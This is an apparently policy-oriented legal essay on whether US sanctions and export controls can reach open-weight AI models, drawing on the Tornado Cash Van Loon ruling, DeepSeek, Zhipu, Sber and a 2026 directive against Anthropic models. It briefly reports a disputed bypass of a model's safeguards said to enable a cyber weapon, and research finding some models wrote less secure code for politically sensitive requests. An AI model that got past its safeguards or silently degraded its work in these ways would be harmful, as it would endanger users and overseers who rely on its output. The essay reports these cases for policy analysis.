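Models also have network effects, though weaker ones. A popular model attracts fine-tuned versions, compatible tools and people who know its quirks. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese companies are counting on this when they give weights away to sell the services around them. A model that lost its users would slowly lose these benefits too.

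Meta's Llama models show how slow that can be. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. Llama's share of new derivatives fell from 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent in February 2026, as developers moved to the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even so, people and programs downloaded Llama models another 152 million times between September 2025 and March 2026.

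A model run locally also doesn't depend on intermediaries like block builders. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Chinese military project that called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet, where no outside company could have interrupted their use.

Outsiders cannot count the uses of an open-weight model the way they can count Tornado Cash deposits. Even large commercial uses can stay hidden. Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the base model.

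The threat of restrictions may even increase demand for weights. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to two of Anthropic's closed models. Granier recalls in the blog post *The Kill Switch Was the Preview* that people were soon advising one another to keep usable weights offline as insurance. Mixer users cannot stockpile privacy in this way, because their privacy depends on what other people do later.

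### Why legal doubt could still work

All of this assumes people run models on their own machines. Most people can use the largest models only through a hosting company, which may decide that hosting them isn't worth the legal risk. Stigma can also reduce use without any technical barrier. Cristodaro and colleagues concluded that Tornado Cash's bad reputation kept newcomers away more effectively than any blocklist did.

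Switching models can also be easy. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it could drop most of its uses of Chinese models almost immediately, although replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. A company that can switch this easily might give up a model over a fairly vague legal threat.

Price is the main thing that keeps such companies from switching models. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) attributes the growing popularity of Chinese models in the United States to their affordability and efficiency. American open-weight models were also weaker for much of 2026. The best of them came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the ranking that the congressional investigators used, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The treatment of Chinese models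 since 2025 partly shows whether legal doubt outweighs price.

### The DeepSeek app and the DeepSeek weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, runs a chatbot on its own servers and publishes the weights of its models. In early 2025 governments acted mostly against the chatbot. In January Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to block the chatbot. In February Taiwan barred government departments from using DeepSeek's AI services, and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices, according to Benzinga.

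South Korea went further and halted new downloads of the app for the general public. The app left the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores on 15 February, and DeepSeek agreed to work with the privacy regulator, the Associated Press reported. The app had about 1.2 million smartphone users in the country in late January. They could keep using it, DW's *DeepSeek* (2025) noted, and Nover found that the website was still open to everyone. The app returned on 28 April, after DeepSeek accepted some of the regulator's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

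The effect of the ten-week removal on Korean use is hard to determine. The regulator had no estimate of the number of users, and the app was losing its novelty elsewhere. In China, where the authorities had not banned it, average monthly downloads fell by more than 72 percent from 81 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*. A similar fall in South Korea would therefore be weak evidence that the removal reduced use.

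The weights did much better than the app. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The starting point was low, because the model that made the company famous came out only that January. Even so, such a large increase suggests that bans on the app did not scare people away from the weights.

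There was also little reason why they should have. The Korean regulator objected to how the app handled personal data, and someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends DeepSeek no data. Samm Sacks, a technology expert quoted by Semafor, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server.

### A blacklisted developer

The closest thing to sanctions on an open-weight developer is the US listing of Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. On 16 January 2025, the US Commerce Department added the company and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, a trade blacklist (Federal Register, 2025). Anyone exporting items covered by US export rules to a listed company needs a licence. The listing therefore limits sales to Zhipu, but it did not stop Americans from downloading Zhipu's models.

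Zhang (2025), in a news report on the listing, relays the company's prediction that it would not substantially affect its business. Companies usually say this, but later events were consistent with the prediction. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the company's June 2026 release to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Zhipu's revenue reached $105 million in 2025, having doubled every year since 2022. It might have grown faster without the listing, but the listing clearly did not make everyone avoid the company's models. CAISI, a US government agency, itself downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers.

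The listing may still have made it harder for Zhipu to build new models. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that newer limits on computing power and American companies' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' output have delayed Zhipu's GLM-5.5. Neither measure affects the copies of earlier models that people already have.

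### Pressure on American companies

During 2026, US officials considered much stronger measures. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel in June approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Just Security lists other proposals, including warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. The most drastic was to restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions, including those on Tornado Cash. In response, 179 AI companies signed a letter against restricting the models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them.

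*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by 15 October the US government had not put the developers on the Entity List over claims that they had copied American models. The threat remained, and on 21 October China's commerce ministry said it opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

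Congress concentrated on government purchasing. A House bill of 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar rule on the Defense Department and extend it to derivatives. Neither was law in mid-October. Zhou still expects a chilling effect, because a company that sells to the government may find it simpler to avoid Chinese models altogether. This forecast is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted the companies that have done so.

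Two House committees also put pressure on individual companies. In April 2026 they opened an inquiry into Airbnb, whose chief executive had said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Anysphere received a letter at the same time, and DoorDash received one in July.

The committees' report of 20 November gives no sign that the inquiry drove the three companies away from Chinese models. Airbnb was using Qwen to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run.

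The inquiry may have led other companies that fear a congressional letter to stop mentioning the Chinese models they use, which is easier than giving them up. Airbnb attracted attention because its chief executive had publicly praised Qwen. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concedes that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one.

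### Downloads and hosted use

The figures that Lambert and Brand collected cover the period just before and after the early restrictions:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads of Chinese open models | 97 million (March 2025) | 1.15 billion (March 2026) |
| Total downloads of US open models | 177 million (March 2025) | 723 million (March 2026) |
| Chinese models' share of new derivatives | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February 2026) |
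| Chinese models' share of hosted open-model use on OpenRouter | 2.8% (late 2024) | 72.7% (January 2026) |

OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers send requests to hosted models. Its customers depend on a company to run the model, so stigma should affect them most, but their use of Chinese models kept rising. In the week of 3 August 2026, they ran 34.25 trillion tokens (fragments of text) through Chinese models and 9.17 trillion through American ones, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but it took the numbers from OpenRouter's public ranking. OpenRouter probably attracts developers who compare prices, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

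Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. Automated systems download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that serves a million customers from one stored copy may count once. Qwen accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of all the downloads tracked. The totals therefore reflect small models, which people can run without anyone's help, more than the large ones that businesses deploy.

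There is slight evidence that users of large models avoid developers under official pressure. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with the norm for its size and age. Two American models, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super, reached 17 to 20 times the norm, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 fell well short of it. Governments had singled out DeepSeek and Zhipu, so stigma could be the reason. But Moonshot, which had attracted less official attention, also did badly, so the DeepSeek and Zhipu models may simply not have caught on. CAISI found that a month after its release, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent of the downloads that OpenAI's gpt-oss models had at the same age.

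Scientific papers also provide evidence about model use, since researchers normally name the model they used. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) studied papers that relied on a single family of models. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin found that 37.1 percent of the 2026 papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China. Papers in the second group used other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones, at 18.5 percent. That could reflect unease about Chinese models, but language, habit and local advice would produce the same gap.

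This record suggests that warnings and partial measures would not cause a collapse in use like the mixer's, but it doesn't show that a real prohibition would fail. The Tornado Cash sanctions barred every American from dealing with the mixer, whereas the measures against Chinese models covered an app, government devices or exports to one company. An IEEPA ban would probably end most open use by large American companies within months, given how quickly DoorDash says it could switch. It would have far less effect on private use or use in other countries.

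### Who stays away

Cautious institutions are the first to stop using a model under this kind of pressure. Many South Korean agencies and companies had blocked DeepSeek on their networks before the regulator halted new downloads, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns*. Federal contractors would probably be next. Startups seem to care less, and CEPA describes American and European ones moving to Chinese models while policymakers in Washington argued over what to do.

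Criminals have the least reason to stop using an open-weight model, because a procurement rule is unlikely to deter someone already willing to commit a serious crime. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026 using a Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

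This order is the reverse of what a measure against misuse needs. The problem is also worse than it was with Tornado Cash, where thieves lost some of their cover when lawful depositors left. A hacker would lose nothing if Airbnb stopped using Qwen, but defenders might lose a useful tool. The Atlantic Council recounts that after a break-in at Hugging Face in 2026, the company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems for forensic analysis because hosted models had blocked the work.

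The order makes more sense if the worry is lawful use. The House committees fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models, and they cite research in which some of these models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Keeping such models out of government systems and power grids would reduce that risk even if every criminal ignored the rule.

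## Does the ruling that immutable code is not property apply to model weights?

The ruling mostly does not apply to model weights. A US ban on a foreign open-weight model would probably rest on IEEPA, as the Tornado Cash sanctions did. In November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that IEEPA gave OFAC no power over the immutable pool contracts, because nobody can own them. People own their copies of a model, so that reasoning does not apply to weights. An American's copy may still fall outside IEEPA, because the foreign laboratory that developed the model may have no interest left in it. The court did not decide what counts as an interest.

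### The argument in *Van Loon*

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury in September 2022. One had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. Another had turned to it after someone connected his cryptocurrency to his physical address. On appeal they argued only that OFAC had exceeded its powers, and Willett agreed, in five steps:

1. IEEPA lets the President block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest.
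2. The Act does not define "property", so the word keeps its ordinary meaning from 1977, when Congress passed the Act. Property is something a person can own. Dictionaries of the period agree, and so did the Treasury's own brief.
3. Owning a thing requires some control over it, and above all a right to exclude other people.
4. Nobody can exclude anyone from the pools, because nobody can change or remove them. Even the North Korean hackers OFAC was targeting could still withdraw their money.
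5. The pools are therefore not property, and OFAC could not block them.

The fourth step is the weakest. A right to exclude is a legal claim that a court can enforce, but Willett's evidence is mostly about what people are technically able to do. A stolen painting remains property even if the police have no hope of finding it. The argument still works for the pools because nobody had the technical power to keep users out, and the government identified nobody with a legal right to do so. But a developer may have a legal right to exclude others from using model weights even if it has no technical means of stopping them.

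### Why the lower court had upheld the sanctions

Fifteen months earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas had ruled for the government in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023). Judge Robert Pitman started from OFAC's regulations rather than dictionary definitions. He reasoned that in national security matters, a court should accept an agency's application of its own regulations unless that application is plainly inconsistent with them.

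Pitman found that the founders, the developers and the token holders' governance body were an association, which OFAC's rules allow it to sanction. An association is ordinarily a group of people who combine for a common purpose, and this group had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors and set up a scheme for paying relayers. The users objected that many TORN holders never vote. Pitman answered that a company still exists when many of its shareholders don't vote.

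Pitman also found that the pools were property. OFAC's definition of property includes "contracts of any nature whatsoever", and he treated a smart contract as a unilateral contract, which is an offer that a person accepts by doing something. The users had compared a smart contract to a vending machine, and he pointed out that vending machines are used to make unilateral contracts.

Under OFAC's rules, a foreign interest can be "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". The governance body earned fees in TORN from the roughly 84 percent of Tornado Cash transactions that used relayers. Pitman relied on a case in which Hamas had an interest in the funds of the Holy Land Foundation, a charity that raised money for it. The users argued that a power company profits from hot weather without owning the weather. Pitman agreed, but wrote that the company does own its plant and equipment, and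 he thought the contracts were more like those.

This reasoning was fairly standard in 2023. In June 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of deferring to an agency's permissible one. Willett started from that rule, which explains much of the reversal but not all of it, because he also concluded that the pools did not meet OFAC's own definition.

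### The government's answers on appeal

The Treasury again argued that the pools were contracts. Willett replied that a contract needs at least two parties, and that a user of an immutable pool has only software on the other side. A person who makes a unilateral offer can withdraw it until somebody completes the requested act. If the developers ever made such an offer, they ended it when they gave up control. The comparison to a vending machine also fails, because the machine's owner still controls it and can restock it, unplug it or take it away.

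The court also rejected the argument that the pools were a service. Willett held that a service involves human effort, and that the pools are a tool somebody may use in providing one. In any case, a client who owns a right to legal services does not own the lawyer. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) called the court's view a stark departure from OFAC's practice, because OFAC has long barred Americans from exchanging services with a sanctioned party whether or not anyone "owns" the service.

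The Treasury's comparison with patents and copyrights matters most for AI models. Patents and copyrights are intangible, like the pools, and their owners profit from them. Willett rejected the comparison for two main reasons. First, Tornado Cash does not profit from the pools, because relayer fees come from a separate registry contract that can be changed, and the record did not show that any foreigner had collected them. Second, somebody owns the rights that a patent or copyright confers, but nobody owns a pool. The Treasury had also left this justification out of its original evidence, so it came too late. OFAC's closing phrase, "any other property", did not help the Treasury because it still covers only property.

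The reply about profit is less convincing than the reply about ownership. People pay relayers only because the pools exist, so the fees look like at least an indirect benefit from the pools. But that is relevant to whether Tornado Cash had an *interest* in the pools, which the court did not need to settle.

### What the court left open

Willett took no position on whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" or whether it had an interest in the pools. The users had also lost a free speech claim in the lower court, which they did not appeal. Pitman held that the right to donate to a cause does not include a right to use a particular service. Contracts that someone can still change may well be property, since their operators can disconnect them.

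Congress wrote IEEPA before the modern internet, and Willett acknowledged in the opinion that leaving uncontrollable technology outside OFAC's authority has real drawbacks. He thought only Congress could fill this gap. A new statute could therefore authorise sanctions on ownerless software without conflicting with the ruling, as long as it respected the Constitution.

The Treasury delisted Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025, before the lower court had entered the judgment that the Fifth Circuit ordered. It had asked for a stay of the case three days earlier, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. On the day of the delisting, the Justice Department filed a notice telling the court that the case was moot, meaning that nothing remained to decide. One of the developers, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list. The Office of Foreign Assets Control dropped the cyberattack order as a ground for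 listing him but kept the order on North Korea, according to its *Notice of OFAC Sanctions Action* (2025).

Pitman did not accept that the case was over. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory* quotes him observing that the Treasury had described the delisting as discretionary and had not promised not to sanction Tornado Cash again. MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) reports that on 28 April he held the designation unlawful and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

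A parallel case in Florida ended without an appeals court deciding whether the sanctions were lawful. The think tank Coin Center (2022) sued, calling Tornado Cash a tool that helps Americans keep their privacy. Judge T. Kent Wetherell upheld the sanctions in October 2023. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal* show that he rejected a freedom of association claim partly because one plaintiff kept Tornado Cash in a "regular rotation of privacy tools" and so had other tools to use. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit threw out that judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*.

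No other appeals court has contradicted the Fifth Circuit's reading of IEEPA, but that reading binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A judge in California could read the statute differently in a case about an AI model.

### What there is to own in a model

Winston & Strawn's *U.S. Appeals Court Rules That the Department of Treasury Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) describes the ruling as narrower than it first appears. The court dealt with a deployed instance of the software and did not suggest that the code itself is not property. Tornado Cash's developers could therefore hold a copyright in the code while nobody owns the pools that run it.

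A model also involves several things that different people can own:

| What OFAC might try to block | Can anyone own it? | Does the foreign laboratory have an interest in it? |
|---|---|---|
| The copy on an American's computer | Yes, the computer's owner | Only through a copyright or a licence |
| The copyright in the weights | Yes, if there is one | Yes, unless it has sold or given up the copyright |
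| The licence agreement | Yes, each side owns its contract rights | Yes, especially if it collects fees |
| The laboratory's own hosted service | Yes | Yes |

An engineer in Ohio who downloads a model can delete the copy, or lock the computer to keep everyone else from using it, so the copy passes the test in steps 2 and 3 of *Van Loon*. A court would then have to decide whether a foreigner has an interest in the copy, and US copyright law treats owning a copy as separate from owning the copyright.

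Whether copyright protects model weights at all is disputed. US law requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a machine-generated picture. The training program sets the individual numbers in a model, so no person chooses them. In favor of copyright, developers choose the data, the design and the training goals, and copyright does protect the machine code that a compiler automatically produces from a program. The compiler comparison seems weak because a compiler translates something a person wrote, whereas a developer never writes a version of the weights for the training program to translate.

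If the weights are copyrighted, the laboratory's inability to take files back from people who have them probably does not matter. Patent holders also cannot directly stop others from using their inventions and rely on lawsuits, yet Willett accepted that patents and copyrights are property. If property depended only on practical control, a film would stop being property once enough people had pirated it.

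### A restrictive licence from a foreign laboratory

Suppose a foreign laboratory publishes a model under a licence that forbids some uses, charges large companies a share of their sales, and ends if the user breaks its terms. OFAC then puts the laboratory on its sanctions list.

Most of the facts that defeated the government in *Van Loon* are absent here. The contract has two parties, the laboratory can end it, and the money goes directly to the laboratory. An American company that kept paying would be sending funds to a blocked person, which is an ordinary sanctions violation.

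The outcome is less clear for a small company that owes nothing. OFAC could argue that by running the model, the company is using rights under a contract in which the laboratory has an interest. That argument is strong under OFAC's definition and reasonable even under a narrower one, because the laboratory can still sue the company or terminate its licence.

Copyright matters most for people who got the file from a mirror. They may never have agreed to the licence, and a contract generally binds only those who accept it. The laboratory can still object to their copying if it holds a copyright, which gives it some legal interest in what they do. Without one, it has no obvious claim against them, and OFAC would struggle to show that the laboratory has an interest in their copies.

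### A permissive licence and no developer

Suppose a small foreign company releases a model under the MIT licence and then dissolves. The licence lets anyone use, change, share or sell the work, provided they keep the copyright notice. Nobody collects fees, and there is no company left to add to a sanctions list.

This case is the closest a model comes to the Tornado Cash pools, although a dissolved company's rights seldom go unowned. A creditor or shareholder may take over the copyright. The new owner could object if someone removed the notice, but could do little against anyone who followed the licence. OFAC might call even that an interest "of any nature whatsoever", but a court interpreting the statute independently would probably require a more substantial interest.

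If weights have no copyright, no foreigner has any interest in the Ohio engineer's copy, so IEEPA's power to block foreign property does not extend to it. The engineer is in the same position as a Tornado Cash user after *Van Loon*, although here the file is property and belongs to an American. Unlike the pools, copies of the weights can have separate owners. An identical file on a sanctioned bank's server would belong to the bank, and OFAC could block that copy if it were within US jurisdiction.

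### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA also gives the President no power to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. This exemption played no part in *Van Loon*. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. Congress added the exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. It does not cover exports that certain other laws control.

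Courts have given weight to the word "indirectly." In *TikTok v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols stopped an IEEPA order that would have removed the Chinese-owned app from American app stores. The government said it was regulating business transactions, but Nichols found that the order would probably restrict, at least indirectly, the videos and other material that people exchange on TikTok. A federal judge in Pennsylvania reached a similar conclusion a month later in *Marland v. Trump*. Neither judge had to decide whether software is itself informational material, which is the question for a model file.

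*United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011) came closer to that question. A chemical engineer had supplied Iranian companies with a program built around a database on the chemical industry, and claimed the exemption. The Third Circuit upheld his conviction. It accepted OFAC's rule that the exemption covers only materials already "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, which excludes made-to-order work. The court accepted the rule out of deference to OFAC, so a new defendant would have a better chance of challenging it after *Loper Bright*.

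The Linux Foundation's *Key Points for Developers* treats published source code as generally exempt. According to Slashdot's *US Blocks Open Source 'Help' From These Countries*, the guidance limits this exemption to code that already exists. Linux developers had earlier removed eleven Russians from their roles in the project because of sanctions. The exemption is therefore of limited use to people who want to keep working together.

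Weights fit the words of the exemption fairly well, because they are a file of numbers and a published model is complete before anyone downloads it. The best contrary argument is that a model is a working tool, which people download to use and never read. But CD-ROMs could also carry working software in 1994, and Congress listed them without limiting their contents.

A laboratory that fine-tunes a model for a particular customer would probably be outside the exemption as OFAC reads it. A laboratory that answers requests on its own servers would probably be outside it too, because the output does not exist until the customer asks for it.

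### Sanctioning the laboratory or the file

OFAC can already freeze a foreign laboratory's American bank accounts and bar Americans from paying for its chatbot, selling it computing time or helping it train its next model. None of these powers depends on who owns the weights, and *Van Loon* barely affects them. But OFAC would have a much harder time forbidding Americans to run weights they already have.

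OFAC cannot just add a file of model weights to its sanctions list. IEEPA allows it to block property only if a foreign country or person has an interest in that property, which is why OFAC described Tornado Cash as an organisation and the contracts as its property. A ban on the file would also affect people who use it unknowingly, as Cursor's customers did when they used a model built on Moonshot's weights. Willett had a similar worry about Tornado Cash, since anybody can send ether through its pools to a stranger who has not consented.

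Sberbank, Russia's largest state-owned bank, is a blocked developer that publishes model weights. The Treasury imposed full blocking sanctions on it in April 2022 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *U.S. Treasury Escalates Sanctions on Russia for Its Atrocities in Ukraine*, 2022). The bank, which now calls itself Sber, released two GigaChat models under the MIT licence in November 2025 (Business Report, 2025). In July 2026 its newer model, with 432 billion parameters, was available on Hugging Face, an American company's site. The page for ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5* showed about 1,130 downloads for the most popular version.

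OFAC could argue that Sber gains from every American who adopts GigaChat, because free models attract customers to paid services. Pitman's reasoning about relayer fees partly supports that argument. But those fees came in as people used the mixer, while a free download brings Sber at most a chance of later business. If that chance were enough, a sanctioned company would have an interest in nearly anything that made it better known. The Tornado Cash users attacked a similar theory about the price of TORN as "cascading economic causation".

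Hosting the files is not necessarily lawful just because they are still up, since OFAC may have chosen not to act. Running an account for Sber is arguably a service to a blocked bank, whatever the status of the files in it. A volunteer with no connection to Sber who posted a copy would face less legal risk.

Sanctions have caused Russian developers more trouble with hardware. Euronext's *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model* reports that Western restrictions still block Russia's access to advanced chips. According to the report, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, used President Putin's visit to China in May 2026 to discuss buying Chinese-made chips to run GigaChat.

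## Which other laws reach weights that are already public?

Few other laws reach weights that are already public, and none can take back the copies people have. Export controls, the main alternative to sanctions in US law, stop applying to most software once somebody publishes it. The European Commission can demand that a developer recall a model, but the developer cannot retrieve copies that other people have downloaded. Governments have much more power before a release, while one company still holds the weights. Afterward, they keep some power over businesses that host the model or sell products built on it.

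### Export controls and published software

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, determine which exports from the United States need a licence. Emailing a file abroad can be an export. So can giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's home country.

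Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls unpublished weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. But the export regulations exclude software and technology that are already public, provided there are no restrictions on passing them on. This exclusion covers a model on a public website under the MIT licence, but might not cover one whose licence forbids redistribution.

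An American can therefore send Kimi K3.1 Pro to a friend in Brazil without a licence. Running it at home is not an export, and downloading it from a Chinese developer is an import, which these regulations do not cover.

It is harder to say whether BIS could block an American laboratory's first upload. The regulations apply to the weights only until they are published, and the upload publishes them. The laboratory would argue that nobody needs a licence to publish, while BIS would argue that an upload sends the file to every country at once.

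BIS wrote the exclusion and could narrow it. It did so for guns in 2020, when it kept control of files that are ready to 3D-print a firearm, even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for weights would let the government punish Americans who post or mirror a model, but it wouldn't affect the copy in Brazil.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips but also controlled model weights for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations but did not cover open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule divided countries into three tiers. It barred exports of closed weights above the threshold to the bottom tier, which included China, according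 to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Outside the top tier, which consisted of close US allies, only companies based in a top-tier country could store these weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

If a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, the rule covered the result only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. If the open model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the company would have had to add more than 10²⁶, a quarter of the combined 4 × 10²⁶, before it needed a licence. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that.

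The American export controls also exempted closed models that had fallen behind open ones. If it would take 5 × 10²⁶ operations to match the best open-weight model, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ needed no licence. This was sensible, since a licence requirement protects little when a foreign buyer can download something better for free. But it also meant that a Chinese laboratory could have loosened the controls by releasing the weights of a stronger model.

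On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to begin, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls what followed a "non-enforcement policy", which would leave the text formally in place. In practice, nobody has needed a licence under the rule.

### The directive of June 2026

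BIS can also send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence, with immediate effect and without publishing anything. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June 2026. It required a licence before any foreign person in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so within hours it disabled Fable 5 and a second model for everyone. The recall was complete because the weights had never left servers under Anthropic's control.

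The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified it. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could yield a working cyber weapon. Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

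On 26 June a second letter allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 was back online the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

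The legal case for the directive was weak. BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives evidently thought existing export controls did not cover remote access, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the controls to cover it. One of the two provisions the Commerce Department relied on concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners everywhere.

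The department might have answered that access to a model is as good as a copy, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers (a method called distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from object code, but the regulations still let companies share object code with foreigners inside the United States. The comparison is persuasive for foreign users inside the country, but it does not settle the question for users abroad.

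Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have invoked the exclusion for published software. That seems doubtful, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not download it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so no court had to decide the matter quickly.

Export law therefore applies more clearly to public weights than to hosted access, although hosted access is easier to control in practice. Weights are clearly something a person can export, but officials cannot stop them at a border once they are public. Access to a hosted model may not be an export at all, even though a single letter was enough to end it in one evening.

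Open-weight developers quickly took advantage. Lawfare reported that on 13 June Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and promoted it as a model any business could download and run itself. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that "lives in one place", and that the dangerous capabilities were already spreading. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an earlier version of Mythos completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two. Both models were closed, though, so the tests are evidence that a second company had the capability, and a second letter could have covered that company.

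### Review before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, an executive order set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before their release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the threat of immediate export controls backs the review. On 26 June another developer announced that it had shown the government its new models and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners.

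A pre-release review matters more for open weights than for closed ones because it may be the last chance to act, while the developer can still delay the upload or give testers early access. The review works only if the law reaches the developer, and most of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Before release, the obvious chokepoint is the developer's own storage. After release, controls on people are more promising than controls on files. BIS already restricts the support Americans may give to foreign military intelligence, even when the items involved are outside its regulations. An American engineer could therefore need a licence to adapt a public model for such a customer, although anyone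 may download the model. Controls could also target chips, because the largest models need many of them.

### Proposals to ban open weights

US officials suggested restrictions on Chinese open models in 2026, including export controls, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Export controls would be an odd way to keep out a Chinese model, since Americans import it. Executive Order 13873 of 2019 fits better because it lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries. The department used this power in 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software.

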